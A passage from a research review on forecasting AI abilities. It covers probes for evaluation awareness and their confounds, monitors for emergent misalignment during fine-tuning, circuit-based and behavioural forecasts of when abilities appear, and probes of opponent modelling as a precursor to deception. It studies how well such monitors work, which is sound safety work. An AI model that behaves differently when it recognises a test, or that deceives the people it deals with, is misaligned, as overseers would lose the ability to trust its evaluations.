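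The direction is no more informative in this layer, because Manek computed it at the token of the answer, such as "A" or "B", and the starting vector for "A" is the same whatever question came before it. An AUROC of 0.754 here therefore can't be evidence that the model recognised a test. It suggests that the two halves of the dataset use different words, and that a probe can exploit the difference without any computation by the model. Most of the other scores in the table are no higher than 0.754.

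Prompt format can mislead a probe in a similar way. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat. When she rewrote ordinary requests as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. It classified none of the evaluation prompts phrased as conversation as evaluations.

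Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, and the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. This probe may have learned other quirks of the four datasets, since its test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts. The 203 pairs are also a different kind of training data from benchmarks and chat. Still, any study that scores a probe on items whose wording or layout differs between the two classes needs this kind of control.

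### Choices that can create a trend

With only one or two sizes per family, differences between families can look like an effect of size. Suppose one family scores 0.65 at 1 billion parameters and 0.60 at 4 billion, and another scores 0.80 at 14 billion and 0.75 at 70 billion. The signal weakens with size in both families, but a line fitted to all four points rises.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also favours larger models, because they have more layers to choose from. Even if no layer carried any information, chance would typically move each AUROC about 0.03 away from 0.5 with 400 items. If layers varied independently, the furthest AUROC would be about 0.06 away in a model with 24 layers and 0.08 away in one with 80. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real difference is smaller, but it still pushes the trend upwards.

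The best layer also depends on which tokens researchers read the activations from. In the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, Heidari and colleagues could separate evaluation from deployment only in the earliest layers when they used the last token. When they averaged over all tokens, the middle layers worked too.

Measuring the distance from 0.5 discards the sign of the difference. An AUROC of 0.3 means that the probe usually ranks the items in the wrong order, yet it counts the same as 0.7. A probe that responds to something irrelevant, such as formality, could score above or below 0.5, and the measure would count both as awareness. Heidari and colleagues found AUROCs below 0.5 at several layers, especially in OLMo 3. Manek warns against interpreting the sign in the 11-model study, because the method builds the probe direction at the answer token but averages the score over the whole prompt.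 Researchers could avoid the ambiguity by using the same token position for both steps and fixing the sign in advance.

A rising power law is also the wrong shape for this quantity, because it has no upper limit and the AUROC's distance from 0.5 cannot exceed 0.5. Suppose the distance is 0.1 at 1 billion parameters, 0.2 at 8 billion and 0.3 at 27 billion, so that it grows with the cube root of size. Extending this curve gives an AUROC of 1 at 125 billion parameters and an impossible 1.1 at 216 billion.

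### Are larger models simply easier to probe?

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, avoid this problem by fitting the probe's error, $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$, which can keep shrinking without falling below zero. They built six datasets, each with up to a million labelled examples, for tasks such as judging whether a statement is true and detecting harmful requests. Each example is paired with another that differs only in the words that decide the label, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising vocabulary. They tested 20 models from five families.

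With a million labels, the error for a model with $N$ billion parameters was close to

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

On true and false statements, the Qwen 2.5 family had $A = 0.147$ and $\alpha = 0.216$, so doubling the model's size lowered the error by about 14%. With $D$ labels, the error was roughly

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \left(0.5 - E(N)\right)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

where $B$ is about 3,400. The second term is the error that remains because the probe has seen too few examples. It shrinks faster in larger models: the 0.5-billion-parameter model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best error, and the 72-billion-parameter model needed about 240.

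The 203 prompt pairs provide 406 labelled examples. For the task of telling true statements from false ones, the formula gives these AUROCs:

| Parameters | With a million labels | With 406 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 8B | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 70B | 0.94 | 0.72 |

With 406 labels, the distance from 0.5 grows more than fivefold, from 0.04 to 0.22. Much of that growth occurs because a probe learns faster from a few examples in a larger model. These figures are only illustrative, since the formula describes a trained probe that reads all layers, and its estimates can be off by several hundredths. But a small set of prompts could produce a rising curve like Chaudhary and colleagues' even if larger models were no better at recognising tests. The same doubt applies to reports that belief probes improve with model size.

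Larger models being easier to probe can't explain Manek's results, because that would make the scores rise with size. Qwen 2.5 appears in both studies, and the error on true and false statements fell from 0.18 in its smallest model to 0.056 in its largest. The evaluation signal showed no comparable improvement. Either the signal does not strengthen with size in this family, or a direction from the 203 pairs transfers poorly to the other dataset. Nayan and colleagues provide some support for the second explanation. Their probes, trained on the Situational Awareness Dataset itself, scored at least 0.98 on reworded held-out items, including in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the size at which Manek's transferred direction reached only 0.66.

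Wu and Wei also offer a possible reason for the dip at 7 billion parameters, which is that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model may be harder to probe in general. On true and false statements, their probe needed 6,200 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.80 in this model, but only 3,100 in the 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model has fewer layers (28 compared with 36), though this may not be why it needed more labels.

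### Training changes the signal at a fixed size

Finished models of different sizes often also differ in their training. Nayan and colleagues found that the ability to classify conversations as tests rose by only about 0.07 AUROC for each tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Comparing a small untuned model with a large tuned one could therefore make an effect of tuning look like an effect of size.

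*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) held size constant by following one 32-billion-parameter model family through training. It measured how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate was about 1.2% at the end of pretraining. It rose sharply when developers fine-tuned the model on example answers, fell after training on preferences between answers, and rose again by about half during reinforcement learning.

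The example answers probably explain the first increase. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written them, and 21% of its answers to safety prompts mentioned a possible test. The OLMo model may have partly learned to copy such remarks. Extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted this unless they had been trained on similar answers.

The internal signal developed differently. Heidari and colleagues found that a probe could already separate evaluation from deployment prompts in OLMo 3 before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on example answers strengthened the separation, and later training stages hardly changed it. Across the six models they studied, the probe's score on a prompt was at best weakly related to whether the model mentioned being tested, with correlations below 0.19. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they are predicting the probe's results or the model's statements.

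### What a sound extrapolation needs

Researchers should fit each family separately, using models with the same training procedure. In Wu and Wei's results, doubling a model's size multiplied the error by 0.76 to 0.93, depending on the family. Each fit also needs several model sizes. When Wu and Wei used only two neighbouring Qwen sizes, the estimate of $\alpha$ ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and a negative value would mean that larger models are harder to probe. With four sizes covering about a tenfold range, the estimate stayed between 0.17 and 0.25. In Chaudhary and colleagues' main trend, only the Gemma 3 family had that many sizes.

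Mixture-of-experts models, such as GPT-OSS, use only some of their parameters for each token, so a forecaster has to choose how to count parameters before fitting the curve. Wu and Wei found that two such models behaved like ordinary models with somewhat fewer parameters than their total, but many more than the number used per token.

The probe also has to measure the same thing at every model size. Researchers should choose its layer and sign on one set of prompts and report its score on another. Both sets should include evaluations that look like ordinary requests and ordinary requests that look like evaluations. A score based only on word counts would show how well the prompts can be separated without the model. Repeating the procedure with different numbers of labelled prompts would show whether the signal has levelled off or a larger model merely needs fewer examples.

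Each model also needs a control probe for a distinction of similar difficulty that has nothing to do with testing, such as whether a request concerns cooking or gardening. If the errors of the evaluation probe and the control probe fall at the same rate as models grow, the larger models are easier to probe in general. A faster fall in the evaluation probe's error would be evidence of growing evaluation awareness.

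The forecaster should then predict a larger model's result before measuring it, and compare the prediction's accuracy with that of simply assuming no change. Wu and Wei did this for their own tasks, using Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to predict the errors of the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models. With the most labels, 68% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, compared with 23% when assuming no change. Internal signals can therefore be extrapolated across a more than tenfold increase in size, at least when every model already has the signal and researchers can train a new probe on plentiful labels.

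Such a forecast estimates how easily a probe can read the information in a larger model. To predict how much the information affects behaviour, researchers would have to extrapolate the effect of an intervention. Heidari and colleagues added the evaluation direction to the activations of two OLMo 3 models and rated how clearly the models' answers mentioned a test, from 0 to 3. The average rose by up to about 0.7 in the 7-billion-parameter model but only 0.2 in the 32-billion-parameter model. The two figures can't establish a trend because the researchers searched a narrower range of layers in the larger model, but there is no reason here to assume that a signal's influence grows with model size.

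## Scoring circuit-based forecasts against behavioural ones

Wu and Wei tested their extrapolations by predicting larger models' results before measuring them. Researchers who propose early-warning signals for new abilities have rarely tested them this way. The most thorough attempt is *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, in which Gunner Levi Howe predicts when small transformers will learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

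### How to score a forecast of arrival

The forecaster must first define when a capability has arrived. Howe uses the copy advantage, which measures how much better a model predicts a random sequence the second time it appears. Howe counts induction as having arrived when the advantage reaches 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. At 2 nats, the model gives the correct token about 7.4 times as much probability on the second appearance as on the first. An earlier rule set the threshold at half of each run's highest score, but Howe switched to a fixed threshold after one outlier late in a Pythia run distorted the arrival date.

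The forecaster then watches the run and may raise one alarm. The lead time is

$$\text{lead} = t_{\text{event}} - t_{\text{alarm}}$$

A late alarm earns no credit, and a run that acquires the ability without any alarm counts as a miss.

A long lead time is weak evidence by itself, because anything that happens early in training comes before the event. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) examines 179 networks that grokked. An internal sign of structure tended to appear before the late improvement, but the networks had memorised their training data even earlier. Within a task, when the sign appeared was only weakly related to when the network grokked. A forecaster should therefore also report whether runs with earlier alarms tend to have earlier events. Howe uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly and close to 0 when they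 are unrelated.

To count false alarms, researchers need runs in which the ability never develops. A run that stopped too soon is a poor test, because the ability might have developed with more training, making the alarm correct. Howe therefore made blocked runs, which cannot acquire induction. Some used training text without repeated passages, so induction would not have helped predict it. Others used one-layer models, which have no earlier layer for the previous-token head that induction relies on.

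The number of blocked runs limits what a clean record can show. If none of $n$ independent blocked runs sets off an alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 45% for five runs, 26% for ten and 9% for 33, the total number that Howe made.

A useful forecast also includes a range. Howe sets the range by split-conformal calibration, which uses the forecast errors on finished runs. To get ranges that contain the event 90% of the time from 15 such runs, a forecaster sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.9 × (15 + 1) = 14.4, rounded up to 15, which is the largest. If that error is 150 steps, each new range is the predicted step plus or minus 150. This works only if new runs resemble the old ones, so the forecaster has to check how many new events fall inside their ranges.

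The last requirement is a blind test. Howe fixed every threshold and range, recorded them publicly and only then trained models with new settings.

### Thirty runs that differ only by chance

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on the same artificial language with the same settings, varying only the random seed. Passages in the language recurred at varying distances, so a model could not predict a repeat from position alone. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts this step from batch size and context size, so it would have given the same prediction for all 30 runs.

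The alarm went off when the score of a previous-token head in the first layer reached 0.10. The alarm dates had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the arrival dates and preceded them by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of training.

A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, at 0.977. Howe had chosen this threshold with hindsight, to make the loss perform as well as possible. Even so, its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it came 25 steps too late. It mostly detected the change while it was happening. The copy advantage also rose slightly before its main jump, but the timing of this early rise was almost uncorrelated with when induction arrived (−0.03).

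The head also allowed narrower forecast ranges. A forecaster who made the same forecast for every run would need a range 1,750 steps wide to include all 30 events. After calibrating on 15 runs, Howe used ranges about 300 steps wide, and the event fell within the range in all of the other 15.

These results need not conflict with those of Aoyama and colleagues, who found that a graded behavioural test improved about as early as the induction heads' own scores. Howe tracked the previous-token head, which forms before the induction head. The same order appears in public checkpoints. After 1 billion tokens, OLMo 2 has the previous-token head but no copy advantage. The copy advantage is present at the next checkpoint Howe examined, at 21 billion tokens.

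### Blind tests and a language that misleads the alarm

The first blind test used a wider model and less repetitive text. All ten events fell within the predicted ranges, with a median lead of 1,012 steps. The second used a different artificial language, and nine of ten events fell within the predicted ranges. Neither test produced a false alarm, though each had only three blocked runs.

The blocked runs in these languages turned out to be easy cases. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in them anyway, but its score never rose above 0.061 in the original set. A model can predict the non-repeating text from the current token alone, so it doesn't need the previous token.

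Howe then designed a language in which the preceding token does help, whether or not anything repeats. The previous-token head now formed in all ten blocked runs and set off a false alarm in each, between steps 650 and 4,400. Belief tracking could mislead a monitor for deception in the same way.

The fix was to require both the previous-token head and the early rise in the copy advantage at the same evaluation. Howe had specified this combination before training the models. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. Across the ten runs that learned induction, the combination appeared in the same order as induction did, a median of 1,900 steps earlier. The behavioural signal alone would not have been enough, because it briefly gave false alarms in two runs.

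Behaviour may still have mostly determined when the combined alarm went off here. A lead of 1,900 steps implies that the alarm typically came after step 5,000, when the head had probably been active for some time. If the head was already active, the alarm went off only once the copy advantage rose, so early behaviour was informative in this language, although it had been useless in the first one. A developer could not have known in advance which signal would matter more.

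### From a fixed delay to a ratio

The first two blind tests used a fixed delay of about 975 steps between the alarm and the arrival of induction. This delay does not hold when training speeds up or slows down. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long.

The ratio of the two dates was more stable. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the way to the event, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with

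$$t_{\text{event}} \approx 1.19\,t_{\text{alarm}}$$

and a range from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm date. An alarm at step 5,000 therefore predicts arrival near step 5,950, within 5,550 to 6,800. The old rule would have given almost the same date, 5,975. For a slower run with an alarm at step 15,000, the ratio predicts step 17,850, within 16,650 to 20,400, while the old rule gives 15,975.

Howe found the ratio in finished runs, then tested it blind with a new learning rate. All five events fell within the predicted range. But five events is a small sample, and a rule whose ranges contained only 55% of events would pass the same test about one time in 20.

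The new range is also wide, covering 1,250 steps for an alarm at step 5,000. That is not much less than the 1,750 steps between the fastest and slowest of the original 30 runs. The rule is most useful when the developer doesn't already know roughly how long the ability takes to learn.

Howe has no established explanation for the ratio, and it may differ for other abilities or architectures. All the evidence on timing comes from one ability in small models trained on artificial languages. Researchers already knew that induction depends on a previous-token head, but nobody has identified a comparable precursor for deception. The rule also works only for forecasts within a training run, not across model sizes.

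### Internal signals that failed

Before turning to language models, Howe tried the same scoring on 466 grokking runs, and many signals failed. The runs covered modular arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition, and some included interventions that changed the time to generalise by a factor of up to about 100.

On the digits, a forecaster that combined several internal features had a median lead of 10,400 steps in ordinary runs, or 60% of the delay, with no false alarms on the blocked runs. It stopped working when the interventions changed the usual relation between weight size and generalisation. The interventions disrupted the features that had kept its false alarms low. A simpler probe for the learned content still gave a long lead but was prone to false alarms. Howe did better by combining that probe with a range of weight sizes in which earlier experiments had shown that generalisation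 was possible, which preserved a lead of 12,400 steps.

Forecasting was harder on the arithmetic runs, where no forecaster could keep its false-alarm rate at 5% or below, because some networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful ones did before they improved. Thresholds fitted to either task failed on the other. A spectral signal that had seemed to give a lead of 34,200 steps was mainly detecting the interventions. A developer who changes the training procedure therefore has to retest a monitor, even one with a perfect record.

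Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested an internal monitor for it in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and, every ten steps, measured how far the activations had moved along seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. They used these movements to predict how often the model would give misaligned answers, and flagged a checkpoint if the prediction was above 6%.

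On datasets not used to build it, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. But it gave an early alarm in only four of the 24 runs that became dangerous. In 16 it fired at the checkpoint where behaviour crossed the limit, and in four it fired later, so the median lead was zero. The monitor detects misalignment that is already there and does not forecast it. It could still save money by showing when to run a full behavioural test, since it needs only the activations from 115 neutral prompts.

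### Fine-tuning small models to predict larger ones

Several methods predict abilities without any knowledge of circuits. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, begin with models that still perform at chance. Fine-tuning such a model on examples of the task makes the ability appear earlier, at a higher pretraining loss, and more examples move it earlier still. They describe the score of a model with pretraining loss $L$ after fine-tuning on $D$ examples as

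$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E(D) - L,\,0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $E(D)$ is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. To predict what happens without fine-tuning, they set $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

For example, suppose a score starts to rise at a loss of 2.1 after fine-tuning on 6,400 examples, at 2.0 with 1,600 and at 1.9 with 400. Each time the number of examples falls to a quarter, the threshold drops by 0.1. Going from 400 examples to about six takes three more such steps, so a model that is only prompted, without fine-tuning, should begin to show the ability at a loss of about 1.6.

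Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the results with models of 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. They then left out the later checkpoints to find how early they could have made a successful prediction. For the earliest successful prediction on MMLU, the exam benchmark, the models that first showed the ability had used 4.3 times as much computation as the best model in the fit. The factor was 3.9 on mathematical word problems, but only 2.3 on the grammar test and 1.9 on the common sense test.

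A margin of 0.1 nats can allow large errors in predicted model size. Snell and colleagues also predicted how large a version of Llama 2 would need to be to begin solving a set of difficult programming problems. They estimated 325 billion parameters, within a range of 250 to 500 billion. The loss of such a model would be only about 0.15 nats below that of the largest existing version, which has 70 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats would change the predicted size by a factor of nearly three. Nobody could check this forecast, because no such model existed. The four successful predictions were not blind, since the researchers knew the true thresholds and compared several formulas on the same benchmarks.

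The method is particularly difficult to apply to social abilities because Lu and colleagues' theory-of-mind training may have taught small models rules that fit only the question templates. A forecast based on such improvement would predict when larger models learn the templates. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up the formation of a mechanism or brings out one that already exists. Measuring the belief-tracking circuit before and after fine-tuning could help answer this.

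### Counting rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, look for abilities that small models have in a very weak form. They sample answers to a question until one or two are correct, up to about 100,000 attempts. If $r$ correct answers take $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. For many tasks, they expect the rate $P$ to depend on the number of parameters $N$ as

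$$P(N) = \exp(-c\,N^{-\alpha})$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The logarithm of $P$ then shrinks by the same proportion each time the model doubles in size. Suppose one model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and a model twice as large succeeds once in 1,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a quarter. If it keeps doing so, the next three doublings give success rates of 0.6%, 2.1% and 5.4%.

Hu and colleagues used models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the performance of one with 2.4 billion. Their most accurate prediction was on a programming benchmark, where they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and measured 5.990%, a relative error of 0.05%. In the other three cases the errors were about 2%, 3% and 19%. The 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times as much computation as the largest model in the fit.

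In a separate group of eight tasks, which required models to follow unusual patterns in the prompt, performance on five improved faster with model size than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models succeeded too rarely to tell. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain two circuits for the same task. If each follows the formula but one improves faster, that one eventually takes over, and extrapolating from small models then underestimates performance. They tested this only by showing that a formula with two circuits fits the curves better. If they are right, examining the circuits could warn a forecaster that the behavioural trend is about to change.

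The method works only when a random guess almost never succeeds, which rules out false-belief questions with two possible answers. It could suit a bargaining task where the model must reach a particular deal with a well-informed opponent, if luck rarely produces that deal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a related method for estimating the risk of rare harmful behaviour in a finished model. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers can use the highest risks found in a small sample of queries to estimate the risk across up to 1,000 times as many queries.

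### Fitting benchmark scores to loss or computation

Developers can also fit a curve that relates benchmark scores to loss, and extend it. In support of this approach, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that a single curve related average accuracy on five benchmarks to validation loss (the loss on text outside the training set), whatever the model's size or training method.

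Performance on a single task is less regular than an average over many. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as the loss fell. On others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, or jumped. The trend could also depend on experimental details. For example, performance on a common-sense benchmark followed a smooth curve in one study and an irregular one in another, which used fewer answer choices. A developer may therefore be able to predict average performance across many tasks but not the one ability they are worried about.

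Small models can also give a misleading trend if researchers don't tune them well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the loss of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They could not see a reliable trend with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. The search is practical because the smallest models take less than an hour to train on one graphics processor. However, small errors in the fit still grow as the forecaster extends the curve.

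Within a single training run, the most accurate recent forecasts use text written by experts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each token of a worked solution, for example how often the correct token is among its five best guesses. A model may predict a solution's tokens well long before it can produce a solution itself. The researchers fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and predicted its scores on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much training.

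| Predictor | Average error on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Predictions of expert text | 2.4 percentage points |
| Amount of training | 5.5 percentage points |
| Loss on general text | 5.9 percentage points |

The errors varied widely around these averages. The fit based on loss was off by 0.1 points on one science benchmark and by 13.1 on a harder version of it. The expert-text method was the most accurate on five of the ten benchmarks. All the results come from a single training run, and they concern the final score, not when an ability first appears.

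Failures are particularly hard to predict from training curves. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave forecasters the first 20% of 682 real training runs, along with the settings and usually some of the code. Each method's score was the fraction by which it reduced the error of repeating the last observed value, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On the noisier rewards from reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. No method could reliably identify the runs that would later fail. None of the forecasters had access to the models' activations, so the results don't show whether an internal signal would have helped.

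### Lead, cost and record

Circuit-based and behavioural methods predict different things, but we can measure the lead of both in the same way, as the computation at the predicted point divided by the computation at the time of the forecast.

| Method | What it predicts | Ratio of computation | What it requires | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howe's ratio rule | when induction arrives in the current run | 1.11 to 1.36 | a known precursor, blocked runs | 5 of 5 events in a blind test |
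| Snell and colleagues | the loss at which an ability appears | 1.9 to 4.3 | training examples for the task | four benchmarks within 0.1 nats, not blind |
| Hu and colleagues | a larger model's success rate | about 2.6 | automatic checking, very many attempts | errors of 0.05% to 19% in four cases |
| Patel and colleagues | a final benchmark score | about 18 | expert solutions | average error of 2.4 points in one run |

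On this measure, the behavioural methods forecast further ahead. They also apply to abilities whose mechanism nobody understands, and those of Snell and Hu can inform a decision about whether to train a larger model. The circuit method has the better record on the narrower task of predicting when an ability will appear within a training run. It is the only one of the four with a measured false-alarm rate and the only one that researchers have tested blind on new settings.

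The compute requirements are also difficult to compare. Howe trained 118 small language models on one consumer graphics card. Blocked runs for belief tracking would take far more compute, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 needed at least 300 billion tokens before its false-belief score settled above chance. Thirty-three blocked runs of that length would use 9.9 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as the model's developers used to train it. A few such runs may still be practical. Barez and colleagues describe 6.9-billion-parameter models that never acquired certain dangerous biological knowledge because researchers had removed it from the training text. Text that requires a reader to track beliefs would be harder to find and remove, because it occurs in nearly all fiction.

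No published study seems to have compared circuit-based forecasts with these behavioural methods on the same ability in the same models. The comparison of the previous-token head with loss and early copying comes closest, but it left out fine-tuning, mass sampling and expert text. There is no scored forecast, circuit-based or behavioural, of when a social ability will appear.

Researchers could run a first comparison with existing checkpoints. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Pythia models with ten random starting points at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. These models are an exception to Howe's claim that public models have only one run per configuration and so cannot be used to test forecasts for individual runs. The same ability to complete a repeated pattern appeared at very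 different points in training, and some of the smaller models never learned it. Those models could help measure false alarms, although some might have learned the pattern with more training.

Baherwani and colleagues also found a plausible internal signal. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that had an ability and imposed them on the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the improvement. The patterns seem to be what the earlier model lacked. But the result doesn't show that they could have predicted the jump, because the team chose the heads after seeing it and the patterns changed in the same interval as the ability.

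For a fair test, researchers would choose the heads and thresholds using five of the ten starting points, then predict when the ability would appear in the other five. They could compare these predictions with those from Snell and colleagues' behavioural method, which works with checkpoints from a single run. Both methods would use the same checkpoints and computing budget. Most of these checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the test could not detect a shorter lead and would need an ability that takes much longer to learn than induction.

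## From tracking beliefs to strategic behaviour

Developers could predict exactly when a model will begin to track beliefs and still not know when it will start to deceive or outplay anyone, because a model can represent what others know without acting on it. Zhu and colleagues found this gap between representing and acting in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Researchers can study it more closely in games, because they know a game's hidden facts exactly and, in simple games, can calculate the best action for any belief about those facts.

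### What a model knows about its opponent

Playing a game well usually requires opponent modelling, or inferring another player's strategy, private information or goals from their actions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studies this in three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) using three kinds of game.

In the repeated matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same time and receive payoffs from a table that both can see. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. The second game is a simple form of poker in which three players each hold one card, numbered from 1 to 20, and bet for up to three rounds. The third is The Chameleon, a party game for four. Three players know a secret word and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the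 chameleon is.

Just before the model chose its action, the researchers read its activations with linear probes trained to predict the hidden fact. They also asked the model for the same fact in words. The probes were more accurate in four of five cases: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game (the pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone), an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The model's answer was more accurate only for the secret word. For that word, the researchers had no trained probe and compared the activations with the model's vectors for the candidate words. This method may be less accurate than a trained probe, which could explain the exception.

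A probe could in principle work out the answer itself from a record of the moves. To test this possibility, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the moves and payoffs that Llama had seen. This predictor was nearly as good as the probe at identifying the opponent's strategy, which requires little more than counting how often the opponent has played A. But it did no better than chance at identifying the equilibrium or which of two described types the opponent belonged to, whereas the probe beat chance on both. Llama had therefore computed something that is not directly available in the raw record.

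Much of this ability seems to come from pretraining. Versions of Qwen3 8B and 14B without instruction tuning mostly showed the same pattern, with probes more accurate than stated beliefs. Accuracy did not rise steadily with size. The 32-billion-parameter model was the most accurate on average, but which of the two smaller models was more accurate depended on the hidden fact.

### One matrix game

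The payoffs below come from one of the study's prompts and show what the model earns.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Model plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

If the opponent plays A with probability $q$, the model's two actions earn on average

$$U(A) = 3.7q + 9.1(1-q), \qquad U(B) = 8.5q + 4.2(1-q)$$

Another prompt describes two types of opponent, one that plays A 28% of the time and one that plays it 63% of the time. Against the first type, playing A earns 7.59 points and playing B earns 5.40. Against the second, A earns 5.70 and B earns 6.91. The best action changes from A to B when $q$, the probability that the opponent plays A, rises above about 0.505.

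Suppose the opponent has played A five times and B three times. Each A raises the odds of the second type over the first by a factor of 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, and each B lowers them by a factor of 0.72/0.37, or about 1.95. If the two types were equally likely at the start, the second is now almost eight times as likely as the first, so the model should play B.

A probe might show that the model's activations contain this conclusion, yet the model may still play A too often. Against the second type, choosing at random would earn 6.30 points a round, while always playing B would earn 6.91. Over many such games, Llama closed 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play, which would be about 6.51 points a round here. Playing the best response to the strategy that the probe read from Llama's activations would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

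Across the three models, acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of matrix games. This figure overstates the gap because it comes from comparing the best action with the model's probabilities for A and B, so even a 1% chance of the worse action counts as a loss. Llama's 34.4% is a better guide to how much payoff the model was giving up.

Part of the loss occurred simply because Llama favoured the letter A, even when the prompt listed B first. When A was the better action, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was better, B's probability was much lower and varied widely.

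The researchers also added the probe's direction to the activations to make the model act as if it faced a different opponent. This moved the model's choices closer to those it made when it actually faced that opponent in about 70% of matrix games, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in the poker game, the intervention did no better than chance. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's direction may be only one part of a richer representation the model uses to choose, so the weak effect doesn't show exactly where the computation goes wrong.

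### An early signal without a date

If models represent their opponents long before they can exploit them, a probe could give developers an early warning. But developers cannot use the probe to predict how much time they have. Llama's beliefs already contained nearly all the information it needed for the matrix games, so more accurate beliefs would hardly have changed its potential payoff. The remaining improvement depended on how it turned beliefs into actions.

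A small change late in training could take a model from tracking beliefs to behaving strategically. For example, removing a preference for one letter would require no new understanding of other agents, but it could noticeably improve the model's play. A belief probe would show nothing unusual during this change.

A model can also act on its beliefs in one game but fail to do so in another. Sobotka and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini, whose activations are not public, by comparing its actions with its stated beliefs. The best response to those beliefs would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of trials in games with two actions and in 28.1% of trials in games with three. A developer who tested only the simpler game could conclude that the model had learned to act on its beliefs.

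A model can even play well without the expected belief. In one condition, the prompt described the two types of opponent only by their payoffs, so the model had to work out how each type would play. The probes identified the opponent least accurately in this condition, but Llama chose the best action 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%, more often than when the prompt stated the strategies outright. The models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves and the payoffs, without deciding which type they faced. A monitor that relied on detecting a representation of the opponent's type would have missed this ability.

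Beliefs also became less reliable as games went on. In the worked example, each B should cut the odds on the second type by almost half. Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later. Across the matrix games, the correlation between actual and ideal updates fell below half its initial value by round 10. In poker and The Chameleon, the same drop took only three turns. Probes tested on short exchanges could therefore overestimate a model's ability to keep up a deception, which requires it to notice when the other side becomes suspicious.

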